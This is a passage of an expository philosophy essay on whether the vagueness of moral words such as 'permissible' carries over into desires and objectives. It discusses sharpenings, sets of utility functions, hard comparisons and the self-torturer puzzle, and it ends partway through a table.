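# Whether vagueness in moral terms carries over into desires and objectives

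## Vague moral terms and what it would mean for a desire to be vague

A word is vague when it has borderline cases, which are things it neither clearly applies to nor clearly fails to apply to, even for someone who knows all the other facts. "Tall", "bald" and "heap" are the standard examples. "Harmful", "fair" and "permissible" seem to be vague too. People use these words to state desires, such as to avoid harming others or to do only what is permissible, and a legislature or a company may use them to write an objective. Philosophers disagree about whether the vagueness of the word carries over into the desire or the objective (transfer, for short), partly because "a vague desire" can mean several different things.

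The recurring example in this literature is about Darryl, a father who has taken his two-year-old daughter to a city park and is watching her play. Schoenfield (2016) presents it in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* and credits it to Ian Proops, and Spencer (2022) calls it Darryl's Diversion in *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*. Darryl may look away for one second but not for five minutes. May he look away for 30 seconds, or 31, or 32? The answer depends on how many other adults are nearby, how sensible the child is and what time of day it is, but even with all of these fixed, no particular second looks like the last permissible one.

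A list of 300 possible diversions, from one second to five minutes, each a second longer than the one before, is a sorites series (from the Greek for "heap"), and it generates a paradox. A one-second diversion is permissible, and one extra second never seems to turn a permissible diversion into an impermissible one. Applying that principle 299 times leads to the false conclusion that a five-minute diversion is permissible. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, gives the classic version, in which a million grains make a heap, "heap" has no sharp boundary, and so a single grain makes a heap. Every theory of vagueness needs an account of which step fails, and these accounts differ a good deal. Here the series is more useful as a test for vagueness, because a word that lets someone build one is very probably vague.

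Borderline cases are the usual mark of vagueness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry notes, but they are easy to confuse with plain ignorance. Schoenfield separates the two with the example of Kidd's Orange Red, an apple whose colour is on the border between orange and red. You can hold the apple and measure the light it reflects and still not know whether it is red. A driver who wonders whether the light was red when she went through a junction is merely missing a fact, because a photograph would settle the question. Darryl with a stopwatch is in the same position as the person holding the apple. Some philosophers think that vagueness is a special sort of ignorance, of a sharp boundary that nobody can locate, but even if they are right, a closer look at the park won't help Darryl. Schoenfield stresses one large difference between the two cases, which is that people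 worry about whether they acted permissibly but not about whether an apple is red.

J. Robert G. Williams gives a moral example of the same contrast in *Indeterminate Oughts*. You may have promised at a party to vote for Mary. If you can't remember whether you did, you are missing a fact. But suppose you remember every word, the words could be taken either way, and you were neither clearly too drunk to make a binding promise nor clearly sober enough. Then you aren't missing any facts, but you still can't say whether you promised.

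Vagueness also differs from ambiguity. "Permissible" might mean permitted by law or permitted by morality, and a speaker can clear that up by saying which she means. Even then, the question about 31 seconds remains open. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science does class vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity, since one vague expression corresponds to many possible readings. That use of the term is defensible, but it obscures the fact that the speaker usually has none of the many exact readings in mind.

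Vagueness can lead to moral disagreement. Constantinescu's *Moral Vagueness* describes a borderline case as one with strong reasons both for and against applying the word. A person who feels both sets of reasons is torn, and two people disagree when each feels a different set. Russ Shafer-Landau and Derek Parfit have both used this to explain why some moral disputes never end. But much moral disagreement doesn't involve borderline cases. A strict Kantian may hold that a person stops being honest with the first lie. That is a sharp boundary, and someone who rejects it is disputing the Kantian's moral view. Borderline cases also differ from moral uncertainty, which is not knowing which moral claims are true. Someone may know exactly what life in a virtual-reality simulation would be like for a friend and not know whether such a life is good, without thinking that the case is borderline.

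### Which moral words are vague

Aristotle advised readers of the *Nicomachean Ethics* not to look for more precision than the subject allows. Constantinescu develops the point by listing the symptoms of vagueness and finding all of them in moral words. Honesty comes in degrees but has no units, so one person can be much more honest than another without anyone being able to say by how much, even with a full count of their lies. No particular number of lies marks the end of honesty, and some people are neither clearly honest nor clearly dishonest. One more very small lie makes no difference to whether someone is honest, which gives rise to a sorites series.

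Other words that describe a specific way of behaving well or badly are also vague. Causing a barely perceptible pinprick during an injection is not cruel and causing agony is, but there is no obvious boundary between them. Constantinescu's example for "harmful" shows that a word can stay vague even when the law sets an exact limit. Watching hardcore pornography would harm a child of seven and, he supposes, does not harm a man of forty. The law puts the limit at eighteen, but nobody concludes that the same film is harmful to a boy one second before he turns eighteen and harmless one second after.

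The most general moral words are also vague. It is wrong to draw 5,000 millilitres of blood from someone for tests and not wrong to draw one. In Schoenfield's example, it is wrong to cut off a person's arm to save one other life but permissible to do it to save a billion. Spencer gives a similar series for "better", comparing a long, mild pain with each of a million short pains. The first short pain is mild, and each one after it is a little more intense than the one before. The first is better than the long pain and the last is worse, but the point where they stop being better seems as hard to know as the number of hairs one can pluck from a head before its owner is bald.

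In all these examples, the word applies when some quantity is high enough, and the threshold is blurred. Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, describes another kind of moral vagueness, which comes from words that stand for a cluster of features. Suppose being morally responsible consists in being rational, governing oneself and being able to act on moral considerations. Someone with two of the three may be a borderline case. There is no single scale on which to set a cut-off, so making "morally responsible" exact would require deciding separately whether each combination of features qualifies.

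Williams explains how vagueness can also enter morality from outside, through the words people use in promises, contracts and rules, which matters for anyone who writes rules. A moral code that forbids breaking promises already contains a vague word, "promise". But even a code with no vague words would have borderline cases if it gave force to whatever people promise, contract or enact. Suppose a parent tells the family that there will be no work at the weekend, or a plumber signs a contract to install a water main safely. "Work", "weekend" and "safely" have borderline cases, so keeping one's word does too. Almost any vague word can enter morality this way. Spencer gives another example: if I consent to being touched only by people who are bald, and Harry is borderline bald, then it seems to be a borderline case whether Harry may touch me.

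A vague word in a rule need not make the verdict vague. A rule about promises, for example, might not apply when it is borderline whether anyone made a promise, and the verdict would then be clearer than the word "promise". Williams takes this possibility seriously for particular rules, but he finds it much less promising as a way to eliminate moral vagueness altogether, because anyone who tries it still has to explain away all the sorites series for "permissible".

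A few moral theories avoid this vagueness. Schoenfield mentions a utilitarianism on which one must always produce the most pleasure, provided that it is never vague which outcome contains the most. She also mentions a theory that ranks acts as better or worse and does not use "permissible" or "required". Ronald Dworkin went further and argued that legal questions, and later ethical ones, always have a determinate answer. But most people who talk about what is permissible hold none of these views, and for them the case that "permissible" is vague looks strong.

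### Wanting something for its own sake

For desires, the most important distinction here is between wanting something for its own sake (an intrinsic desire) and wanting it as a means to, or a sign of, something else (an instrumental desire). In Spencer's examples, someone cares whether a cancer test is positive only because she cares whether she has cancer, and cares whether an expert packed her parachute only because she cares whether it will open. Instrumental concerns like these lapse once she learns the truth about what she cares about for its own sake. If she finds out some other way that she doesn't have cancer, she no longer cares about the test result.

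This gives us a test for Darryl's desire. Suppose he learns every precise fact, meaning every fact that can be stated without vague words, such as a length of time or a number of people. He learns that he looked away for exactly 31 seconds, that his daughter was never in danger, and that nobody noticed. If he wanted to act permissibly only to keep her safe, he has nothing left to wonder about. If he still hopes that 31 seconds was permissible, he cares about permissibility for its own sake. Transfer is a much more serious matter in the second case, because in the first he can drop the word "permissible" and still want his daughter to be safe.

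Decision theorists represent preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. Write *u*(*t*) for the utility of looking away for *t* seconds. For a father who cares only about the risk to his daughter, *u*(*t*) might fall a little with every second, with no threshold. For a father who cares only about permissibility, the natural function is 1 if the diversion is permissible and 0 if it isn't. Then *u*(1) = 1 and *u*(300) = 0, but 31 seconds is a borderline case, and no measurement of the diversion will determine *u*(31). *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) gives the general form of the problem: if an agent wants P for its own sake, one might add one unit of utility to every possible world in which P is true, but where it is indeterminate whether P is true, this method does not yield a single utility function.

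When people express a desire in moral words, as in "Darryl wants to do what is right", the sentence has two readings. It may mean that he wants certain particular things, such as his daughter's safety, and that these happen to be right to pursue. This is a desire for what is in fact right, which philosophers call the *de re* reading. Or it may mean that he wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. This is a desire to do right as such, the *de dicto* reading. Spencer imagines an exhausted parent who loves her child and wants to look away for as long as she permissibly can. Her desire is about the limit as such, not a particular number of seconds. If she became convinced that the limit was 20 seconds, she would aim at 20, and if she became convinced that it was 40, she would aim at 40.

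The vagueness of "right" or "permissible" bears directly on a *de dicto* desire, because the word is part of the description of what the agent wants. A desire for what is in fact right can avoid that vagueness, although it may bring in some of its own through a word like "safe", which also has borderline cases.

### What "a vague desire" can mean

Suppose that Darryl firmly wants never to look away for longer than is permissible. His desire is vague in the sense that there are borderline cases of satisfying it. If he looks away for one second, he clearly gets what he wants; at five minutes he clearly doesn't, and at 31 seconds neither is clear. This vagueness doesn't make Darryl hesitant or confused.

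Sometimes, though, people call a desire vague because it is unsettled whether the person has it, or how strongly. *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason* discusses this idea in the work of the moral philosopher Bernard Williams (not the Williams of the borderline promise), who held that an agent's set of motivations can itself be indeterminate. For example, a man might half want to run a marathon in under four hours. The goal is precise, but it is unsettled whether he wants it, or how much.

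People also call desires vague when the agent's preferences are incomplete, meaning that they leave some pairs of options unranked. In Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts*, a person with a bag of goods to give away can turn left to a shop that raises money for the homeless or right to one that raises money for the arts. She may know exactly how much good the money would do in each place but have no way of weighing one good against the other. She prefers neither shop, but she isn't indifferent between them either. If she were, an extra pound in one shop's takings would be enough to decide her choice, and it isn't enough.

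Philosophers disagree about whether this last phenomenon is a form of vagueness. John Broome thinks it is, because there is no fact about how much art is worth a night off the street, and so it is indeterminate which gift is better. Williams's *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* defends the same kind of reduction for choices between conflicting values in general. Ruth Chang disagrees, and holds that two things can be "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal. Dougherty uses two examples to distinguish the phenomena. In the first, there seems to be no precise point in an embryo's development at which destroying it becomes wrong, though no two values are being weighed against each other. The second supposes that Michelangelo and Mozart are on a par in creativity, and imagines a series of less and less creative Michelangelos. Mozart is eventually clearly more creative,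 but it is vague where in the series this begins. The embryo example is stronger, since the Michelangelo example assumes that parity exists, which Broome denies. It shows that a word can be vague where no values conflict, but not that unranked pairs ever arise without vagueness.

However that dispute is resolved, a desire with vague content might well produce incomplete preferences. A sharpening is an admissible way of drawing an exact boundary for a vague word. On one sharpening of "permissible", Darryl may look away for up to 28 seconds, and on another for up to 35. Suppose he has a message that takes 31 seconds to answer, and he would like to answer it as long as doing so is permissible. Answering then ranks above not answering on the 35-second sharpening and below it on the 28-second one. If nothing favours one sharpening over the other, the two options may be left unranked. The views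 about transfer disagree about whether they are.

### If every proposition is precise

The discussion so far assumes that what Darryl wants can be vague. Philosophers call the content of a desire a proposition, which is true if the agent gets what he wants. Andrew Bacon has defended vague propositions at length, but the orthodox view, as Spencer reports, is that every proposition is precise and that vagueness must lie somewhere else.

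One common argument for the orthodox view assumes that a proposition is just the set of possible worlds in which it is true. It also assumes that the precise facts fix all the others, so two worlds can't match in every precise respect and differ in what is permissible. Then the worlds in which Darryl's diversion is permissible are also the worlds in which some precise condition holds, even if that condition would be long and complicated to write out. Because the worlds are the same, the proposition that the diversion is permissible is the proposition that the condition holds. If the circumstances in the park are held fixed, that condition might be that the diversion lasts no more than 31 seconds.

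Or no more than 30, or 32. If there are only precise propositions to want, the vagueness in Darryl's desire has to be vagueness about which of them he wants. J. Robert G. Williams describes this option for belief, where it is indeterminate which precise content the person believes, and thinks that his account of decisions under indeterminacy could be rebuilt on that basis, though he says that this is a substantive claim and does not defend it. (If vagueness is really ignorance, there is a fact about which proposition Darryl wants, and he has no means of finding it out.)

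On the orthodox view, a desire with vague content becomes a kind of unsettled desire, but it differs from that of the woman who half wants to leave her job, who might settle the matter by thinking harder about her life. Darryl could examine his motives for a year and find nothing that favours 31 seconds over 32, because he never had a number in mind and relied on the word "permissible" to supply one. The same problem arises for written objectives. If a company instructs its staff to avoid harm, and every proposition is precise, there are many exact objectives it might have given them, and neither the word "harm" nor anything in the minds of the people who wrote the instruction need settle which one it gave.

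## The view that desires inherit vagueness from moral terms

If the orthodox view is wrong and people can want things with vague content, then Darryl can want his diversion to be permissible without wanting it to last less than any exact number of seconds. Williams starts from the observation that we "believe, desire, hope, fear, and act under vague guises". The simplest account of such desires is that they are vague wherever the words that state them are. Two arguments support this account, one from what a person wants and one from what her preferences depend on.

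### From the word to the desire

The first argument is about a father who wants to act permissibly and looks away for 31 seconds. He gets what he wants on any sharpening of "permissible" that sets the limit at 31 seconds or more, but not on one that sets it lower. So his desire is borderline satisfied exactly when looking away for that long is borderline permissible.

The vagueness comes from the word "permissible", but the desire isn't about the word. Williams gives the example of Harry, who is borderline bald. Redefining "bald" could change the status of the sentence "Harry is bald", but changing whether Harry is bald would require changing how much hair he has. Similarly, Darryl wouldn't get what he wants by persuading everyone in the park to use "permissible" for anything up to a minute.

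So far the argument shows only that it can be borderline whether a desire is satisfied. Extending it to Darryl's preferences takes a further step. If he wants permissibility for its own sake, he presumably ranks outcomes in which he acts permissibly above otherwise identical outcomes in which he doesn't, so it is unsettled where the 31-second outcome belongs in his ranking. Andrew Bacon rejects this step because he thinks a rational agent who knows all the precise facts has no preference about the vague ones.

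The argument from dependence starts with a case from Spencer, in which one of 99 happy people must decide whether to create a hundredth. If the new person would be very happy, creating them is clearly better, and if they would be miserable, it is clearly worse. Somewhere in between, each option is borderline better than the other. Suppose that, in such a case, the woman deciding knows exactly how happy the new person would be and prefers whichever outcome is better. Then it is unsettled which outcome she prefers, even if both outcomes are described without vague words, down to the last detail of everyone's happiness.

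The dependence doesn't have to be deep. A trustee who has agreed to fund whichever of two projects is fairer will have an unsettled preference if "fairer" is borderline, even if she took the job for the money. But the argument doesn't apply to someone who forms her preferences without considering which option is better. Spencer thinks it is rational to defer to betterness, though he notes that philosophers such as Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson defend views on which such deference looks like a mistake. He uses the case in an argument against Bacon about conditional preferences.

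### A utility function for each sharpening

In an appendix to *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams models inherited vagueness formally. The model starts with a list, *v*, of the features that fix how much an outcome is worth to the agent. A function *f* gives the utility *f*(*v*) of having exactly those features. The agent can be quite definite about *f*, though it may be vague whether a given outcome has the features.

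Next, take a sharpening *s*. On that sharpening, each outcome *w* either has or lacks each feature, and the result is a definite list, *v*ₛ(*w*). Applying *f* to that list gives a number:

*u*ₛ(*w*) = *f*(*v*ₛ(*w*))

Doing this for every outcome yields an ordinary utility function, *u*ₛ, and repeating it for every sharpening yields a set of these functions. The whole set represents the desire, and no member represents it better than any other.

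Williams rules out ways of drawing boundaries that get clear cases wrong, or that count one borderline patch as red while excluding a redder one. In Darryl's case, a one-second diversion is therefore permitted on every admissible boundary, and any that permits 31 seconds also permits 30 in the same circumstances.

Suppose that, for the message that takes Darryl 31 seconds to answer, *f* adds 4 if he answers and subtracts 10 if he acts impermissibly. No other features matter, so watching his daughter without a break scores 0. Suppose also, for simplicity, that there are just three sharpenings, with the limit at 20, 30 and 40 seconds. If the limit is 20 or 30, looking away for 31 seconds is impermissible and answering scores 4 − 10 = −6. If the limit is 40, looking away is permissible and answering scores 4. The table adds three other messages, each also worth 4.

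| Option | Limit at 20 seconds | Limit at 30 seconds | Limit at 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15-second message | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 25-second message | −6 | 4 | 4 |
| 31-second message | −6 | −6 | 4 |
| 45-second message | −6 | −6 | −6 |

Darryl clearly prefers answering the 15-second message to watching without a break, and clearly prefers watching to answering the 45-second message. His preference about the 31-second message is unsettled, because answering scores below watching on two sharpenings and above it on one. He knows exactly how much he cares about the message and about acting permissibly, and his preference is unsettled only because "permissible" is vague.

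Whether his preference is unsettled also depends on how much is at stake. If the 31-second message were worth 12, answering it would score 2, 2 and 12, and he would clearly prefer to answer, even though it would be just as unclear whether he may. With these numbers, his preference depends on whether answering is permissible, and so is unsettled, only when the message is worth more than 0 and less than 10. The range has no upper limit for a father who would never act impermissibly, so his preference stays unsettled however important the message is.

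The same model covers desires unrelated to morality. Williams developed it for the case of Alpha, who cares only about himself and is about to enter the Cabinet, an imaginary machine devised by the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. A person called Omega will come out, and it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha can make Omega rich by investing a small sum now that would otherwise pay for a last party. Williams sets the value of a life that ends at the Cabinet at −100 and adds 100 for the extra years, 100 for riches and 10 for the party. If Alpha is Omega, investing scores 100 and not investing scores 10. If he isn't, investing scores −100 and not investing scores −90.

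If the machine instead gave Alpha a 50 per cent chance of survival, he could average the scores. Investing would come to 0 and not investing to −40, so he should invest. But Williams says there is no recipe for combining the two columns when it is indeterminate whether Alpha survives. The same goes for Darryl. If he believed in an exact limit and thought that 20, 30 and 40 seconds were equally likely, the 31-second message would have an expected value of about −2.67, and he would clearly prefer to keep watching. But if the limit is vague, −2.67 is missing from the set of values, because no sharpening yields it. Williams makes a similar point about beliefs, saying it would be "utterly ad hoc" to fill in the averages between the sharpenings. A philosopher who thinks that vagueness is a kind of ignorance will disagree, since she thinks the exact limit exists and Darryl should treat it like any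 other unknown.

The model alone does not determine whether Darryl should answer. He also needs a rule for making decisions with a set of utility functions, and there are several candidates.

### Hard comparisons

Each utility function in the set ranks every pair of options, but the rankings may conflict across the set. This makes Darryl's choice look much like the hard comparison between the two charity shops, where an extra pound for one shop doesn't settle the choice. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, credit this test to Joseph Raz, who called two options incommensurable when a small improvement to one doesn't settle the choice between them. Darryl's options pass the test, because if the value of the 31-second message rises from 4 to 5, answering it improves on every sharpening, but the scores are now −5, −5 and 5, and he still has no settled preference between answering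 and watching.

Perhaps all hard comparisons are cases of vagueness. Dougherty observes in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* that everyday comparatives can be vague. If Alfred has 1,000 hairs spread across his head and Bert has 1,500 clustered above his ears, it seems vague which man is balder. "Better" can presumably be vague too, and Dougherty sees no special reason to resist this once one has accepted that words like "good" are vague.

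John Broome defends the full claim in his chapter for Andersson and Herlitz. His example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who, during the Second World War, had to choose between staying in France with his mother and leaving for Britain to join the Free French. Broome holds the first option fixed and varies the second, from an easy crossing with a useful job at the end to a dangerous crossing that will probably fail. Leaving is clearly better at one end of this range and clearly worse at the other. In the middle, neither option is clearly better. According to Broome, each sharpening of "better" puts an exact line somewhere in this middle region, with leaving better on one side and staying better on the other. His opponents think that the region contains a stretch where it is clear that neither option is better and that the two are not equal.

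To decide between these accounts, Broome has the student choose twice. On the first day he could leave by a fairly safe route, but he stays. By the next day that route has closed, and he leaves by a more dangerous one. Both versions of leaving fall in the middle region, so neither choice is clearly worse than its alternative. But he ends up taking the dangerous route when he could have taken the safe one. On the opponents' account, both decisions were permissible. If the comparison is vague, he made a mistake on every sharpening, so it is clear that he went wrong but not on which day. Either the safe route was better than staying, and he went wrong on the first day, or it wasn't, in which case staying was better than the dangerous route and he went wrong on the second.

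Broome fully agrees with this verdict. Someone who doesn't share the intuition that the student went wrong has little reason to be persuaded, and Broome himself once held that the student does nothing wrong.

An earlier argument of Broome's relied on what he calls the collapsing principle. On this principle, if it is clear that X is not better than Y, but not clear that Y is not better than X, then Y is clearly better than X. He no longer thinks the principle is always true, because of an example from Luke Elson, who prefers to spend his holidays in large countries but doesn't care how large they are. Ireland is clearly not a better destination for him than France. France is borderline large, so it isn't clear that France is not better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is clearly better, but that would require France to be clearly large, and it isn't.

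Broome calls this example contrived and knows of no more natural property that behaves the same way, but Darryl's concern with permissibility behaves that way. In the table, the 31-second message never scores higher than the 15-second one. It scores lower on two sharpenings and ties when the limit is 40 seconds. So the 31-second message is clearly not better, and the 15-second one is not clearly better, although it might seem to have the advantage. Any all-or-nothing desire for something vague will produce cases like this, so the collapsing principle is a poor guide to the preferences of people with such desires.

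### Chang's dissent

Ruth Chang, also in Andersson and Herlitz, denies that hard comparisons are vague, because stipulating an answer doesn't settle them. If the actor Jason Statham is borderline bald, we can stipulate that he counts as bald, and there is nothing left to ask. But if you can't say whether a career in investment banking would be better than one in interior design, stipulating that banking is better leaves the question of how the two careers compare as open as it was. Chang calls what is left over "resolutional remainder" and thinks that vagueness can't explain it.

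Chang uses a low-stakes example to answer the suspicion that the remainder is only a feeling that comes from how much a career matters. A schoolteacher has to judge which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. If she stipulates that Timmy's is, the question is still open, though the answer matters very little. Another possible reply, similar to one Constantinescu has suggested, is that stipulation never closes questions about value, and that vagueness in such questions differs from vagueness in "bald". Chang responds that someone would then have to explain the difference, and that it would be unclear what the appeal to vagueness still contributed.

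This response seems too quick, because Chang's test gives the same result for Darryl. Stipulating that 31 seconds is permissible does not settle whether he acted permissibly, just as an age limit of eighteen does not settle at what age a film stops being harmful. Yet Chang expects to find vagueness in just this kind of case, a series of diversions that differ by one second. In her own example, someone adds perfume drop by drop to a pile of excrement. At some point it stops smelling disgusting, and she thinks it is arbitrary where we draw the line. So either stipulation can leave a remainder in a case of real vagueness, or the line between permissible and impermissible diversions is arbitrary too, and a father who keeps worrying after he has drawn it is confused. Chang can accept the second option, but it is much less attractive for permissibility than for smells.

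The case for transfer doesn't depend on whether Broome or Chang is right. Chang's argument concerns options that differ in kind, and Darryl's diversions differ only in length. Even where options differ in kind, both sides can accept that "better" has borderline cases. If there is a stretch in the student's range where neither option is better, it presumably has vague boundaries, and someone who prefers whatever is better will have unsettled preferences at those boundaries. Chang's view would change the description of the middle of the stretch. A set of utility functions, each of which ranks staying against leaving, would misrepresent a person who thinks, correctly on this view, that neither is better.

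### Counting only clear violations

Someone who accepts that "permissible" is vague might still try to keep the vagueness out of Darryl's desire. One way is to adapt the rule about promises that Williams considers in *Indeterminate Oughts*, which lapses in borderline cases. Darryl's version would subtract 10 only for clear violations. Since 31 seconds is not a clear violation, answering the message scores 4, and he should answer it. A cautious version subtracts 10 unless the diversion is clearly permissible, so answering scores −6, and he should keep watching. Either rule replaces three scores with one.

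Whether such a rule works can depend on the theory of vagueness behind it. Williams illustrates this with a bower bird for which the value of an outcome is the number of blue objects in it. The bird can peck to the right and create one clearly blue object, or peck to the left and create two that are borderline blue. If we count blue objects, the value of pecking left is unsettled. We could instead count only objects of which it is *true* that they are blue.

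If borderline claims are neither true nor false, the two new objects add nothing, and the bird should peck right. If such claims are both true and false, the objects add two, and it should peck left. If truth comes in degrees, we can add up the degrees. Two objects that are each blue to degree 0.6 add 1.2, which is more than one clearly blue object adds, while two that are each blue to degree 0.4 add only 0.8. Each of these theories gives a definite value, though the values differ. In classical logic and semantics, however, an object is blue if and only if it is true that it is blue, so counting the truths gives the same total as counting the blue objects, and the value is as unsettled as before. A defender of the classical approach who wants to block transfer has to use a word stronger than "true" in the rule, such as "clearly".

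Darryl could adopt such a rule, but he would then want something else. After 31 seconds, a father who wants only to avoid clear violations has nothing to worry about, since he knows that his diversion was not one, but a father who wants to act permissibly may still worry. Williams makes a related point about Alpha, who cares about Omega's welfare if and only if he is Omega. If Alpha ignored Omega's welfare however much was at stake, he would in effect treat borderline survival as death.

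The rules also give bad advice. In another of Williams's bower bird examples, you have promised the bird something blue and can bring it a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. Surely you should bring the spoon. But bringing the fork isn't a clear breach of the promise, so a rule that counts only clear breaches allows it. The cautious rule correctly excludes the fork here, but it fails when the choice is between the fork and a red knife. Surely you should then bring the fork, but neither is clearly blue, so the cautious rule counts both as breaches. Williams uses these examples against theories of how to act when it is indeterminate what one ought to do, but they seem just as damaging to a moral code that contains either rule.

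He gives two further reasons to doubt that such rules could remove moral vagueness altogether. First, the rules don't extend naturally to conflicts of value like the choice between the two charity shops, where it is vague how to weigh one good against another, not whether some feature is present. Second, the new rules may have borderline cases too. A one-second diversion is clearly permissible and a 31-second one isn't, but no particular second looks like the last clearly permissible one. A rule that refers to clear violations therefore only moves the vagueness to a different part of the series.

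### Where the set of sharpenings ends

The vagueness of "clearly" is also a problem for the model. With limits at 20, 30 and 40 seconds, every sharpening makes a diversion of up to 20 seconds permissible and one of more than 40 impermissible. The model is based on the idea that "permissible" has no sharp boundary, but it now has a sharp boundary at 20 seconds, between the clearly permissible and the borderline, and another at 40, between the borderline and the clearly impermissible. Philosophers call the absence of such boundaries higher-order vagueness.

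Darryl's preferences depend on which sharpenings are admissible. In the table, he clearly prefers watching to answering the 45-second message, which scores −6 on every sharpening. If a limit of 50 seconds is also admissible, the message scores 4 on that sharpening, and his preference becomes unsettled. The meaning of "permissible" doesn't seem to determine whether to include that limit. Williams uses finite sets for convenience and expects real cases to involve infinitely many sharpenings, but infinite sets can have the same problem. The set of all limits from 20 to 40 seconds, for example, still stops at exactly 20 and 40.

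The natural reply is that "admissible" is vague. Then no single set represents Darryl's desire, and it is borderline whether a limit of 50 seconds is admissible. Work on belief offers a loose parallel, since many philosophers represent an uncertain person by a set of credences (degrees of confidence) rather than a single number. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, treats such imprecise credences as a case of vagueness, and argues that this evades Adam Elga's well-known argument that rational credences must be precise. One could treat imprecise desires the same way, and regard any exact set of utility functions as a simplification of something with no exact boundary.

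A drawback of this reply is that the model no longer gives an exact list of settled preferences. But the reply doesn't weaken the case for transfer, since a desire that inherits the vagueness of "permissible" should inherit its higher-order vagueness as well. Most of the results also still hold. The preference about the 31-second message is unsettled on any set that includes limits on both sides of 31 seconds, wherever the set ends, and a one-second diversion is permissible on every such set. For a 45-second diversion, it may be borderline whether Darryl has a settled preference at all.

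## The view that vague aims are graded aims loosely described

If a desire to act permissibly can inherit vagueness from the word "permissible", other vague words should have the same effect, and vague desires would be very common. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman (2012) claim that "most of our projects and ends are vague" and that standard rational choice theory can't deal with such projects. One can object that people who describe their aims in vague words usually have graded desires, meaning that they want more or less of some quantity, with no threshold at which they have got what they want.

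Tenenbaum and Raffman's main example of a vague project is writing a book. How good the book must be and how long you may reasonably take to write it are both vague. You have to spend many hours at your desk, but no particular minute is essential. On a Sunday afternoon you might prefer to read one more newspaper article, and reading it wouldn't prevent you from finishing the book. The same is true on every other occasion when you would prefer to do something else, but if you gave in every time, you would never finish the book.

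A vague project in this sense has a vague goal and requires a long series of actions, with success depending on the whole pattern. Writing a book is one example. Darryl's time in the park has the same structure if he decides second by second whether to keep looking away. Someone who wants to give free hair-growth products to all and only the bald has a vague goal but not necessarily a vague project, because she could conceivably achieve it by pressing one button.

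### The self-torturer

On the standard theory, a rational person's preferences fit a utility function, and she always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Tenenbaum and Raffman test this theory on a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn. A person called the self-torturer wears a device that passes an electric current through her body. Its dial starts at 0 and goes up to 1,000. Each week she may turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000 ($100,000 in Tenenbaum and Raffman's version), but she can never turn it down. She can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, though the highest settings are agonising. Each turn seems worth taking, because she gains a lot of money and feels no worse. But if she takes every turn, she will end up in such pain that she would give back all the money to return to 0.

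She prefers setting 1 to 0, setting 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet she prefers 0 to 1,000. No utility function fits these preferences, because its value would have to rise at every step yet finish lower than it began. Under the standard theory, she is therefore irrational. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this hard to accept, since most people would take a large sum for a trivial increase in pain but would refuse any sum for a life of agony.

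Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy defend the standard theory by arguing that neighbouring settings differ in a way that should matter to the self-torturer. If she tried the settings in various orders and described each one many times, she might call one "slightly painful" 96.3 per cent of the time and the next 96 per cent of the time. That would be evidence that the second hurts a little more, and at some point the extra pain will outweigh the money. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply with a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small, independent risk of cancer. Every choice she faces is the same as the last, so if her preferences are stable, the standard theory seems to require her to smoke either every cigarette or none. Yet smoking a few and then giving up looks rational. This is a real difficulty, but it comes from how small risks add up, and it isn't obvious that vagueness has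 much to do with it.

Their own solution starts from a principle they call Nonsegmentation. The self-torturer must stop before the last setting when she faces the whole series, but she must, or at least may, turn the dial when she faces any one of the choices in isolation. They illustrate the claim about isolated choices with Barry, who has chronic back pain and whom researchers offer $100,000 for a single injection that will make his back imperceptibly worse. Surely he may accept, even if his pain is already at the level where the self-torturer should have stopped. The standard theory can't treat the two people differently, because each is choosing between the same two outcomes.

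Tenenbaum and Raffman distinguish the self-torturer from Barry by their projects. The self-torturer wants to make enough money and also to lead a relatively pain-free life. Each project requires her to do enough, over the whole period, to complete it. It also permits her to act for its sake at particular moments, even when something else would better serve her momentary preferences. She may therefore stop at setting 25 or 26, and she is irrational only if the whole pattern of her choices ruins one of the projects. Even then, no particular turn of the dial need have been irrational. Barry faces no series of choices, so his wish for a relatively pain-free life does not permit him to refuse, and he should take the money. Tenenbaum's *Precis of rational powers in action* describes a later book that builds a general theory of rationality around open-ended aims like these.

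Michael Bratman proposes instead that she should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that if she plans to stop at 25 but stops at 26, with more money and still acceptable pain, it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

### Whether the puzzle is a sorites paradox

Luke Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that none of this requires a new theory of rationality. His example is someone who wants a restful night but also wants to stay up as late as she can. One minute never seems to make the difference between a restful night and a restless one, so she keeps staying up one more minute until morning. Her reasoning is a sorites, and on almost every theory of vagueness, its main premise, that losing one minute of sleep never makes the difference, is false.

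Elson uses a precise example to show how the standard theory handles such cases. A shepherd needs 15 stones for a cairn, which is worth 200 units of utility to him. Moving each stone takes half an hour and loses him 4 units, because he misses an episode of his favourite television show. Nightfall is ten hours away. He should watch television for two and a half hours and then move 15 stones, which gives him 200 − 60 = 140 units from the cairn. He does better by waiting until then, but worse by waiting any longer.

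Now suppose that "cairn" is vague, with sharpenings that run from 13 stones to 17. He can wait at most an hour and a half before starting if the minimum is 17, and at most three and a half hours if it is 13. On every sharpening there is a last moment to start, so it is false that he always does better by waiting, even though no moment is clearly the last.

Tenenbaum and Raffman anticipated part of this reply. They say that at each step the self-torturer is asking whether a little more pain is worth the money, not looking for the last bearable pain. Elson answers that this question can generate a sorites too. In his model, each setting brings 5 units of utility from money, while the disutility of pain is about 1.33 raised to the power of the setting. These functions give the following values.

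| Setting | Utility of money | Disutility of pain | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
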